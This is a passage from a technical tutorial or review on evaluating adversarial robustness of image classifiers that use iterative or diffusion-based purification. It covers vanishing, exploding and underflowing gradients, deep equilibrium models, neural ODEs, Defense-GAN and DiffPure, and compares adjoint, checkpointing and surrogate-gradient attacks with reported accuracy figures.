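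A shrinking product makes the whole gradient vanish only if the loop uses the input once, at the start. If the loop uses the input at every step, the derivative is a sum of products, one for each use, and the products from the last few steps contain only a few factors. For example, the loop $z_{k+1} = 0.8z_k + 0.2x$, started from zero, has the derivative $1 - 0.8^T$ with respect to $x$ after $T$ steps, which approaches 1 even though $0.8^T$ vanishes.

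### An example with two wells

The following purifier works on a single number and can be followed by hand:

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - 0.1\,(x^3 - x)$$

This is gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 on $E(x) = \tfrac14x^4 - \tfrac12x^2$, which has two wells, at $-1$ and $1$, and a peak between them at 0. Positive inputs move towards 1 and negative ones towards $-1$, and the class is the sign of the result. The derivative of one step is $1.1 - 0.3x^2$, which is 0.8 at $x=1$ and 1.1 at $x=0$. Over 50 steps, the derivative is $0.8^{50} \approx 1.4\times10^{-5}$ at the bottom of the well and $1.1^{50} \approx 117$ at the peak. Gradients through the same loop can therefore vanish or explode, depending on the input.

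With an input of 0.3, the purifier returns 0.9999 after 50 steps. The first nine factors are above 1 and multiply to 1.46, while the other 41 multiply to 0.00064, so the overall derivative is about 0.0009. If the attacker can change the input by up to 0.35, this derivative gives a linear estimate of at most about 0.0003 for the change in the output. But lowering the input by 0.35 to $-0.05$ moves it across the peak, and the purifier returns $-0.99$, which is the other class.

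PGD finds this adversarial example anyway. The derivative is positive, so an attacker who wants a lower output decreases the input. With a step size of 0.07, the attack proceeds as follows.

| Input | Derivative of the 50-step loop |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.0009 |
| 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| 0.16 | 0.0077 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 6.4 |
| −0.05 | (the class has changed) |

The derivative grows about 7,000-fold on the way, but PGD uses only its sign, and floating-point numbers have about the same relative precision near $10^{-30}$ as near 1.

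### When the gradient becomes exactly zero

With 500 inner steps the same attack can fail. The derivative at 0.3 is now about $2\times10^{-47}$, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so it rounds to zero. This is called underflow. The attack then stays at 0.3 however many outer steps it takes. In 64-bit arithmetic, underflow starts only after more than 3,300 inner steps, and the attack again reaches $-0.05$ in five moves. The purifier is equally weak in both cases, but an evaluator using 32-bit arithmetic would record this input as robust.

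The gradient a program returns depends on how it rounds at each step. If it multiplies by 0.8 repeatedly, it can get stuck at twice the smallest positive number it can represent, because 1.6 of those units round back up to 2. The gradient's sign then survives by accident. Some hardware replaces every number smaller in magnitude than about $1.2\times10^{-38}$ with zero for speed, and there the same multiplication ends at zero. Automatic differentiation of $x - 0.1(x^3-x)$ can also stop short of zero, because the correction term underflows before the direct one. An evaluator can check for underflow by counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero, and by repeating the attack in 64-bit arithmetic or with the loss multiplied by a large constant.

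Attacks that do use the size of the gradient start to fail much earlier. Suppose the input has a second pixel $y$ that the loop doesn't change, and the classifier takes the sign of $x_T + 0.1y$. At the point $(0.3, 0)$, with 50 inner steps, the gradient of this score is about $(0.0009, 0.1)$. An attack limited by Euclidean distance usually moves along the normalised gradient. With a limit of 0.35, it moves almost entirely along $y$ and ends near $(0.297, -0.35)$, where the score is still about 0.96, even though the point $(-0.05, 0)$ was within the limit and would have changed the class. A signed attack with the same limit on each pixel separately moves both pixels equally and succeeds.

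### A purifier that ignores changes and a purifier that hides a boundary

A vanishing gradient sometimes accurately reflects robustness. With the same budget of 0.35, an attacker starting from the input 1 can reach anything from 0.65 to 1.35. The purifier moves all of these points to 1, so no adversarial example exists. After 50 steps the derivative at 1 is $1.4\times10^{-5}$, compared with $9\times10^{-4}$ at the vulnerable input 0.3. After 500 steps both derivatives round to zero and both outputs round to 1, so neither the gradient nor the output shows which input is robust.

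Pascanu and colleagues describe vanishing gradients in terms of attractors, the states an iteration settles into. When the product of Jacobians goes to zero, the iteration is close to an attractor that it would also have reached from any nearby starting point. The set of starting points that lead to the same attractor is its basin. An attacker has to change an image by an amount that depends on the distance to the edge of the basin, whereas the gradient depends on how strongly the loop has contracted by the time it stops. Adding inner steps makes the gradient smaller without moving the edge of the basin. Pascanu and colleagues also note that crossing such an edge is enough to make gradients explode.

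With enough steps, the two-well purifier returns a value close to $-1$ for inputs on one side of zero and close to 1 for inputs on the other. As with rounding, its derivative is then nearly zero except near the jump in its output. A long loop of smooth operations can therefore turn a vanishing gradient into a shattered one.

Finite differences over the attacker's full range can reveal the jump. At 0.3, with 500 inner steps, the central difference is zero for $h = 0.01$ and about 2.9 for $h = 0.35$. This works well because there is only one direction to try. Random restarts also benefit from this, since one in fourteen starts below zero. In an image with thousands of pixels, a random direction is much less likely to cross a boundary, so finding no jump in a few of them is weak evidence of robustness.

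### Exploding gradients and chaos

If the two-well loop used a step size of 2 instead of 0.1, it would become $x \mapsto 3x - 2x^3$. Substituting $x = \sqrt2\cos\theta$ turns this into $-\sqrt2\cos3\theta$, so every step triples the angle $\theta$. After 50 steps, a typical derivative is around $3^{50}$, or $7\times10^{23}$, in size. This sensitivity to tiny changes in the input is called chaos. The derivative is correct, but it describes the output only for input changes smaller than about $10^{-23}$, and over any realistic attack step the output oscillates an enormous number of times.

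A usable purifier can be chaotic in some directions or for some inputs, but not everywhere, because it would then scramble clean images too. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) examined this failure in simulated robots, in optimisers that are themselves neural networks, and in simulations of packed discs. They traced it to Jacobians whose largest eigenvalue is typically above 1. As the number of steps increased, the loss for a simulated robot and a learned optimiser went from smooth to jagged, and the gradients for the discs varied more between random starting arrangements.

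Their robot experiment shows that a correct gradient can be of little use. They tried to train a simulated ant to walk by differentiating through 400 steps of the simulation, and no setting in an extensive search produced a useful gait. When they cut the chain of derivatives at regular intervals, which makes the gradient incorrect, training worked for a narrow range of interval lengths. In a separate test, they shrank the robot's initial network weights by a factor of 100. The eigenvalues then stayed close to 1 and the gradients stopped exploding, so the number of steps alone did not cause the explosion.

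Metz and colleagues also found that averaging the loss over random variations can smooth it but leave the averaged gradient unusable. The individual gradients grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the number of samples needed to average them out grows too. Estimating the slope from differences in the loss avoids this because the loss values stay bounded, but it takes more computation as the number of pixels rises. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) likewise attributes exploding gradients in chaotic simulations to the dynamics, not to computing errors. More numerical precision therefore won't fix an exploding gradient, although it does fix underflow.

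A common remedy for exploding gradients in training is to cap their size, which Pascanu and colleagues proposed so that a single huge step wouldn't move the network's weights too far. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs doesn't need this cap because its steps have a fixed size. Exploding gradients can still hinder the attack, since the signs may change many times within one step.

### Deep equilibrium models

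For loops that settle at a fixed point, there is a way to get the gradient without multiplying through every step. A deep equilibrium model is a classifier built on this idea. It repeats one layer, $z_n = f(z_{n-1}; x)$, until the state stops changing, and classifies from the final state $z^*$. The input enters at every iteration. Because $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial x} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

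with both derivatives of $f$ taken at $z^*$. This is implicit differentiation. For the layer $f(z;x) = 0.5z + x$ the fixed point is $2x$, and the formula gives $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, as it should. The software never has to store the earlier states.

The formula assumes that the iteration has converged. If it stopped early, the formula gives the derivative of a fixed point that the model never reached, but an attacker needs the derivative of the computation the defence actually performs. In the two-well example, the fixed point 1 doesn't change when the input moves slightly, so its derivative is zero, while a loop that stops after five steps from 0.3 has a derivative of 1.34. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) proves that, for quadratic problems, the derivative of the unfinished loop can move further from the derivative of the solution for many iterations before the two converge.

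Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, found both this problem and a subtler one. They trained equilibrium models on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. Their larger models matched a WideResNet-34-10, an ordinary network with 48 million parameters, and the smaller ones matched a ResNet-18 with 10 million. One smaller model used implicit gradients in training, with 8 iterations of the solver that finds the fixed point and 7 of the solver that computes the gradient. It never came near a fixed point, because one more application of the layer still changed the state by at least 75% of its size.

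| Attack on the unconverged model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, gradient through a few unrolled iterations | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, gradient through a few unrolled iterations | 36.39% |
| Square, which uses only the model's outputs | 5.95% |

The implicit attack left the model slightly more accurate than on clean images, a clear sign that the attack had failed. The unrolled attack's failure is harder to notice. The attack without gradients shows that nearly all the robustness measured by the unrolled attack was also false, but an evaluator might accept its figure of 37% because 990 more steps lower it by less than a point.

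A poorly fitting gradient can also mislead an evaluation when the model does converge. Yang and colleagues attacked the final state of the iteration with ordinary PGD, then measured accuracy when the class was read from intermediate states instead. The intermediate states always seemed more robust. The researchers then built a defence that stops the iteration early, at whichever state scores best against that attack on held-out images. This choice favours the states that the attack's gradient fits worst.

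To attack an intermediate state $z_n$, they continued from it for $k$ damped iterations,

$$\hat z \;\leftarrow\; (1-\lambda)\,\hat z + \lambda f(\hat z; x)$$

and differentiated the loss at the end through these few iterations. They also tried a method that updates a gradient estimate alongside the forward iteration. The table gives the lower accuracy from the two methods, each used with 10-step PGD. The first model used gradients through unrolled iterations in training and 8 forward iterations, and the second used implicit gradients and 50.

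| Training and state used | No attack | Gradient from the final state | Gradient from an intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 59.49% |
| Unrolled, early state | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Implicit, final state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 69.29% |
| Implicit, early state | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |

The early state of the implicit model falls by more than 61 points, and in both models the early state is less robust than the final one. Each kind of gradient works best against the state it was meant for and much worse against the other, so neither is stronger in general. A few unrolled iterations were enough. The best attack on the third state of the first model unrolled a single iteration from the first state, and adding more iterations often weakened the attack.

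Yang and colleagues got their best results by averaging all the states before classifying, and they also attacked this defence with gradients averaged over the states. They conclude that equilibrium models are about as robust as ordinary networks of the same size, or slightly more so. At the larger size, the equilibrium model had 54.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 52.19% for the ordinary network. But 10-step PGD reduced the equilibrium model's accuracy to 51.70%, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Yang and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack overfits to inaccurate gradients here. If we take the lowest figure for each model, the ordinary networks are ahead by 0.5 points at the larger size and 1.4 at the smaller, so these results don't show an advantage for equilibrium models.

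Fixed-point iteration alone does not cause the masking. When Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture on clean images only, ordinary PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% at the final state and to 2% or less at all the others.

### Neural ordinary differential equations

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces a stack of layers with an equation for how the features change over time. A numerical solver solves the equation in small steps. SODEF, the defence whose apparent gain disappeared under a better transfer attack, passes features through such an equation. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed equations that provably keep small input changes small. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a network with one of these neural ODE blocks as its first layer kept 62.35% accuracy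 under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, while a comparable network trained on attacked images kept 45.24%.

They doubted their result and compared solvers. Fixed solvers take steps of a set length. Adaptive solvers estimate the error of each step, reject the step if the error exceeds a tolerance, and use the estimate to choose the length of the next step. The figures below are for a larger network.

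| Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Dormand–Prince, adaptive, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Dormand–Prince, adaptive, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |

A conventional neural ODE without the stability guarantee showed the same contrast, with 0% with both fixed solvers and between 36% and 43% under 20-step PGD with the adaptive one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the adaptive steps disturb the gradient PGD follows. They report that the robustness does not hold up against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises a different loss, or against SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

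The comparison is persuasive evidence that the choice of solver affects apparent robustness, but it is less persuasive about why. Huang and colleagues attribute the masking to large error tolerances, which let the step lengths vary more when the input changes. But reducing the tolerance a hundredfold still leaves apparent robustness at 46%, compared with 0% for the fixed solvers. With another adaptive solver, Bosh3, a medium tolerance gave more apparent robustness than a large one. They also trained a separate network for each solver, so the weights differ between the rows. Accepting or rejecting a step is a discrete choice, like keeping the best of several purified candidates, and a tighter tolerance makes these choices finer without removing them.

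### Changing variables

The change of variables that Athalye and colleagues proposed, which they call reparameterisation, avoids differentiating through the loop altogether. Write $g$ for the whole purifier. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the purifier leaves alone:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

For such inputs, $f(g(h(z)))$ is the same as $f(h(z))$. The attacker can therefore optimise over $z$ by differentiating through only the classifier and $h$, which avoids the loop's long product. For example, if the purifier moves images onto a surface, $h$ can be any function that produces only points on that surface. When the search succeeds, the result is an ordinary adversarial example, which the attacker checks by running it through the real defence.

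A failed search is very weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker looks only at images that the purifier returns unchanged. In the two-well example, these are $-1$, 0 and 1. Of these, an attacker who starts from 0.3 with a budget of 0.35 can reach only 0, which lies on the boundary between the classes. The search misses the adversarial example at $-0.05$ because the purifier moves it. The method suits purifiers that leave a large and varied set of images unchanged.

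### Defense-GAN

Generative models seem to meet this condition. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, first train a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an image $x$, the defence looks for the closest image that the generator can produce,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2$$

and gives $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. An adversarial perturbation should disappear, since the generator has learned only from clean images. The search takes a fixed number $L$ of gradient descent steps from each of $R$ random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues list the difficulty of attacking through this loop among the advantages of their method.

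Athalye and colleagues report that when the Carlini–Wagner attack was run through the unrolled loop with no limit on the perturbation, the weakest model misclassified 30% of images and the strongest under 5%. An attacker without a limit can replace the image with one from another class, so a working attack would have reached 100%. They inferred that unrolling the descent had broken the gradients.

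Their first attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, searches among the generator's own images:

$$\min_z \; \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the result close to the original digit. The second makes it adversarial, since $\ell$ here is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from the generator's closest match to $x$ and runs for 50,000 iterations, which takes less than a minute per image. Each iteration needs to differentiate through $G$ only once, so the gradients don't vanish or explode.

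This attack found adversarial examples for every image. The average perturbation was 0.0027 (root mean square per pixel), compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier. A perfect projector would return each adversarial example unchanged, since the closest generated image is the example itself.

The real defence resisted the attack because its search takes a limited number of steps on a loss with many local minima, and often stops at a different generated image, in which case the condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ fails. The change is usually small, but the attack had kept these adversarial examples as close to the original as possible, so they lie only just across the class boundary and a small change can return them to the original class.

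The second attack, BPDA with the identity approximation, succeeded on 45% of images at a maximum perturbation of 0.0051. Athalye and colleagues do not explain why it failed on the rest. One possible reason is that the generator's images form a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, so an accurate projector would discard most of any small change to the input. The identity approximation assumes that every change is preserved, so the attacker probably uses much of the allowed perturbation on changes that the search removes. The random starting points also make the attack harder, because the same input can lead to different generated images on different runs.

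## Computing the full gradient of a long purification process

Purifiers built on diffusion models run a large network about a hundred times on each image. Every operation is differentiable, so the full gradient exists, but computing it in the usual way takes more memory than a graphics card has. Early evaluations therefore used approximations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that one of these made DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, look about 27 points more robust than a better approximation did.

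### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the noise in a noisy image. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from the input image instead. It adds enough noise to mask an adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise and classifies the result.

Adding the noise takes a single operation:

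$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1,000. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at $t=100$, which gives $x_{100} \approx 0.947x + 0.321\epsilon$ under the noise schedule that Lee and Kim report. Diffusion models usually put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255, five times the attacker's usual budget of 8. Much more noise would destroy the content the classifier needs.

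Removing the noise takes 100 steps, each with one call to the network:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

The network's prediction of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and $\alpha_t$ is the ratio $\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. Each step also adds a little fresh noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. The final image $x_0$ goes to the static model.

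### Why back-propagation runs out of memory

The Jacobian of one denoising step is

$$J_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(I - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

To multiply a gradient by the last term, the software needs the activations (the outputs of all the layers) from that call to the network. Back-propagation starts with the last step, so the software has to keep the activations from all 100 calls in memory until back-propagation reaches them. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

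Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps for CIFAR-10 on a 40 GB GPU, and about ten for ImageNet. That is roughly 2 GB per step for 32 by 32 pixel images, so DiffPure's 100 steps would need around 200 GB in the same set-up. The images themselves account for almost none of this, since a CIFAR-10 image stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 12 kB.

Some researchers avoid computing the full gradient by attacking a different loss. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, wanted to protect pictures from people who purify them and then fine-tune an image generator on them. They considered back-propagation through the whole purification process too inefficient and attacked the diffusion model's training loss instead. That loss alone could not distort the structure of the purified image,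 so they added two others. An evaluator measuring a classifier's robustness needs the gradient of the classifier's loss, and several methods compute it with less memory.

### The adjoint method

The adjoint method treats purification as a differential equation, $dx/ds = v(x,s)$, where $s$ measures progress from the noisy image to the purified one. Write $a(s)$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at point $s$. This gradient obeys a second differential equation:

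$$\frac{da}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a$$

Ordinary back-propagation through the classifier gives $a$ at the purified image, and a numerical solver then solves this equation backwards from there to the input. The solver needs the image at each point on the way, so it solves the first equation backwards as well. If the purifier adds noise during denoising, the solver must also retrace the same noise. The method stores only one step's activations at a time and no intermediate images.

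The gradient is inexact because the solver makes some error at each backward step, so the image it rebuilds drifts away from the one the purifier produced. For example, the purifier with two wells follows $dx/ds = x - x^3$, and 50 steps of size 0.1 take the input 0.3 to 0.9999. A simple solver that takes 50 steps of the same size backwards from there arrives at 0.55 instead of 0.3. Near the well, each forward step multiplies the distance to 1 by 0.8, so reversing it requires a factor of 1.25, but the backward step multiplies the distance by only 1.2. The derivatives along the rebuilt path multiply to 0.0001, whereas the true derivative is 0.0009.

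With one pixel, the gradient's sign is still correct, so an attack that uses only the sign would be unaffected. In a full image, Jacobians evaluated at the wrong points also mix the pixels in the wrong proportions, which can change many signs. Smaller solver steps reduce the error, but they bring the result closer to the derivative of the ideal equation, which differs slightly from that of the 100 discrete steps the defence runs.

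The choice of gradient method affected the evaluation of SODEF, a neural ODE defence. Its designers computed attack gradients with the adjoint method. Lee and Kim compared this with direct back-propagation through the solver's steps, using AutoAttack with 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Model and gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SODEF, adjoint | 57.76% |
| Static model alone | 53.69% |
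| SODEF, direct back-propagation | 49.28% |

SODEF seems to add four points of robustness when the attack uses the adjoint gradient, but it reduces robustness by more than four points when the attack uses the direct gradient. Croce and colleagues had already found a small loss of robustness with a transfer attack, which needs no gradient through SODEF, so two quite different attacks indicate that the defence does not help.

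### Checkpointing

Checkpointing computes the exact gradient and saves memory by running parts of the purifier twice. For $T=100$ steps and ten checkpoints, it works as follows.

1. Run all 100 denoising steps without keeping any activations. Save the images $x_{100}, x_{90}, \ldots, x_{10}$ and the random numbers.
2. Load $x_{10}$ and run the last ten steps again, this time keeping the activations. Back-propagate from the classifier's loss to $x_{10}$, then delete the activations.
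3. Load $x_{20}$, rerun the ten steps to $x_{10}$, and carry the gradient back to $x_{20}$. Repeat for each earlier segment until the gradient reaches $x_{100}$.
4. Multiply by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{100}}$, about 0.947, to get the gradient with respect to the input.

The network runs forward 200 times instead of 100, and backward 100 times as before. If a backward run takes twice as much compute as a forward one, the gradient takes a third more compute than with plain back-propagation. Memory holds the activations of ten steps instead of 100, about 20 GB at Lee and Kim's rate.

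Using more checkpoints saves more memory here because the saved images are so small. Storing all 100 images takes 1.2 MB, and back-propagation then holds the activations of only one step in memory at a time. The number of network calls stays the same. DiffGrad, the gradient code in *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), stores the image from every step in this way.

The second run must use the same noise as the first. If the rerun from $x_{20}$ draws new noise, it ends at a different image from the saved $x_{10}$, but the gradient it receives was computed at the saved $x_{10}$. The software then multiplies Jacobians from two different runs, and the product is not the gradient of any purification that took place. Saving the random seed prevents this.

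Kassis and colleagues point out that the noise cancels in the gradient of an ordinary diffusion purifier, so failing to reproduce it has little effect. This is true when every image is saved, because the noise $z_t$ is added at the end of a step and the Jacobian $J_t$ depends only on $x_t$, which comes from memory. With ten checkpoints, however, nine of the ten steps in each segment start from a recomputed image, which depends on the noise. If a purifier uses random numbers in a more complicated way, they must be replayed even when every image is saved.

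### A surrogate with fewer steps

Lee and Kim compute the attack using a shorter purifier. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker adds the usual noise, removes it in 20 steps instead of 100, and back-propagates directly. This gives the exact gradient of the shorter purifier, which is not the same as the gradient of the real defence. The finished adversarial image then goes through the real defence with all 100 steps.

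Lee and Kim tested several step counts on DiffPure and on a deterministic version that adds no fresh noise during denoising. The deterministic defence uses only ten steps, so direct back-propagation fits in memory. All attacks used PGD with 200 iterations and 20 noise samples per gradient, on 512 images.

| Attack gradient | DiffPure, 100 steps | Deterministic version, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 74.38% | 70.47% |
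| Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% | 36.41% |
| Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% | – |
| Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% | – |
| Direct, all steps | – | 35.96% |

The deterministic version tests the adjoint method more cleanly. With the same defence and attack, replacing the adjoint gradient with the direct one lowers robust accuracy by 34.5 points. The four-step surrogate gives a robust accuracy within half a point of the direct gradient's result.

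Four steps are far too few against the stochastic version, probably in part because the stochastic sampler works badly with large steps. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) cut the stochastic purifier from 100 steps to five, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.49% to 68.75%. With DDIM, a deterministic sampler, it fell only from 93.50% to 92.38%. An attacker could therefore try a deterministic surrogate against a stochastic defence. Lee and Kim did this at the same noise level, and accuracy under attack was 46.68%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 44.77% with a stochastic surrogate.

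A surrogate that copies the defence more closely doesn't always make a better attack. Some purifiers add and remove noise in several rounds. Against a purifier with three rounds, Lee and Kim's attack worked best with a two-round surrogate, and against one with five rounds it worked best with a three-round surrogate. Their proposed purifier has eight rounds with 470 denoising steps in total. They tried six surrogates against it and reported the lowest result, 55.82%, from one with three rounds and seven denoising steps. A surrogate with four rounds and 20 steps gave 56.80%. These results are too close to rank the two surrogates, and neither shows how the purifier would do against an attack using its full gradient.

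### Losses at intermediate steps

Kang, Song and Li (2023) combine an exact gradient with an additional loss in *DiffAttack*. Their segment-wise algorithm saves every intermediate image and back-propagates through one step at a time, which is checkpointing at every step. The additional loss addresses vanishing and exploding gradients, which they expect because the computation runs through thousands of layers.

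An ordinary attack measures its loss only at the classifier, after all the denoising. DiffAttack also compares images along the way. Let $x_t$ be the image at noise level $t$ while the purifier adds noise, and $x'_t$ the image at the same level while it removes noise. The attack increases the distance $d$ between them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dev}} = \mathbb E_t\left[\,w(t)\;\mathbb E\, d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

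where $w(t)$ sets how much each level counts. The term for $t=90$ reaches the input after ten denoising steps, so its gradient contains ten factors instead of 100 and is less likely to vanish.

The drawback is that this objective differs from misclassification, so moving the denoised image away from the noisy one may not change the class. Kang and colleagues prove that a large difference between the two distributions implies that the network estimates the image distribution inaccurately, but the theorem does not cover the classifier's decision.

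It is also doubtful that the gradient vanishes where the attacker needs it. Suppose that clean images lay on a flat surface and spread widely along it, and that the network predicted noise perfectly. Any component of $x_t$ perpendicular to the surface would then be pure noise, and each denoising step would multiply it by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(1 - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)$$

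This factor is about 0.98 at $t=100$ and exactly 0 at $t=1$. Components along the surface would keep almost their full size. The Jacobian of the whole purifier would be a projection onto the surface, with singular values of 1 and 0, however many steps it took. The attacker would lose only the directions that the purifier removes. Real images don't lie on a flat surface and real networks make errors, but the example shows that a hundred steps need not make the gradient vanish.

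Kang and colleagues report that DiffAttack lowers robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 points compared with earlier attacks. For DiffPure, according to Kassis and colleagues, robust accuracy was 46.88% under DiffAttack and 70.64% under AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient. When they gave AutoAttack an exact gradient, robust accuracy under it fell to 48.05%, reducing the gap between the two attacks from 24 points to about one.

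They also ran both attacks with the same gradient code, against defences that purify each image several times and take a majority vote. On CIFAR-10, both attacks reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 39.45%. Against GDMP, a related purifier that steers each denoising step towards the input image, DiffAttack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 14.45% compared with 16.80% for the ordinary attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary attack was stronger, reducing the accuracy of one DiffPure-protected classifier to 32.81% compared with 42.21% for DiffAttack. These results give little reason to make the intermediate loss the main attack.

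### DiffPure's robust accuracy since 2022

Nie and colleagues evaluated DiffPure with AutoAttack and the adjoint gradient, which gave the 70.64% above. The next table lists the main later measurements in order, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each tests the final adversarial image with a single random purification. WRN-70-16 is a larger version of the WRN-28-10 classifier.

| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack iterations | Noise samples | Images | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
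|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | 200 (PGD) | 20 | 512 | WRN-28-10 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | 200 (PGD) | 20 | 512 | WRN-28-10 | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | 200 (PGD) | 20 | 512 | WRN-70-16 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | checkpointing | 200 (PGD) | 20 | 512 | WRN-70-16 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | checkpointing | 10 (AutoAttack) | 128 | 256 | WRN-28-10 | 48.05% |

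The first two rows differ only in the gradient, so the 27.5-point drop is a fair measure of how much the adjoint method weakened the attack. Comparing the original 70.64% with 46.84% would be less fair because the attack also changed. When Lee and Kim used AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient, DiffPure kept 63.60% robust accuracy. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD against this randomised defence, although it is usually stronger against static models.

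Li and colleagues were developing a modified diffusion purifier called ADBM and first wanted a reliable attack on DiffPure. They note that a 2023 evaluation by Chen and colleagues used checkpointing and still reported 53.52%, which they attribute to too few attack iterations or noise samples. If they are right, a small attack with an exact gradient was less effective than Lee and Kim's thorough attack with an approximate one.

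With the full 200 iterations and 20 samples, checkpointing lowered the figure to 45.83%. Doubling the samples gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, so more samples or iterations would probably not have strengthened the attack. Attacking one image takes $200 \times 20 \times 100$, or 400,000, denoising calls, not counting the reruns.

The exact gradient's 45.83% is best compared with the surrogate's 51.13%, a difference of 5.3 points, because both figures are for the larger classifier. The surrogate's better-known 46.84% is for the smaller classifier, and using it would make the exact gradient look barely better. If the two groups tested different random sets of 512 images, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 points, so the exact gradient's advantage is likely but not certain.

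Li and colleagues also varied the number of denoising steps in the defence. With the deterministic sampler, DiffPure's robustness was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with a single step. The other 99 steps meant the attack required far more computation, but they added no measurable robustness. A designer who uses this sampler can therefore evaluate a short version of the purifier with direct back-propagation and check whether the long version does better.

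The figure from Kassis and colleagues is not directly comparable with the others because they used a different attack, only ten iterations, many more noise samples and half as many images. They claim that the exact gradient has a 0.23-point advantage over the surrogate, which they list at 48.28%, but that number equals Lee and Kim's mean of 46.84% plus the standard deviation of 1.44. The exact gradient did slightly worse than the surrogate's mean, though the difference is too small to be meaningful on 256 images.

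### Errors in earlier backward passes

In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025), Kassis and colleagues argue that earlier implementations of checkpointing did not compute the exact gradient they were meant to compute. They describe four errors in these implementations, besides the use of too few noise samples.

The network's prediction depends on the image and on the noise level, which is determined by the time. torchsde, a common library for stochastic differential equations, converts the starting time to a different number format and then counts down in small steps. Checkpointing code that counts in ordinary Python numbers rounds differently, so the rerun calls the network at slightly different times. For one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting gradient error was over 90% of the size of the correct gradient with 30 steps and reached 100% with 100 steps.

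The second run can differ from the first because the program loses the noise or chooses a different numerical routine for the same layer. The different routine changed the gradient by less than 0.01%, and forcing the software to use the same one eliminated the difference.

GDMP uses the input to guide every denoising step, so the input affects the result through many paths. Earlier code backpropagated only along the path through the noisy image. It also detached the guidance term, which is itself a gradient. At GDMP's full 36 steps, the error in the computed gradient was more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

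DiffHammer, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, ran the purifier forward in small steps and backward in steps twice as large, using the images from the small steps. Lee and Kim's surrogate uses the same large steps in both directions. In DiffHammer's settings, the mismatch between forward and backward steps caused a gradient error about as large as the correct gradient.

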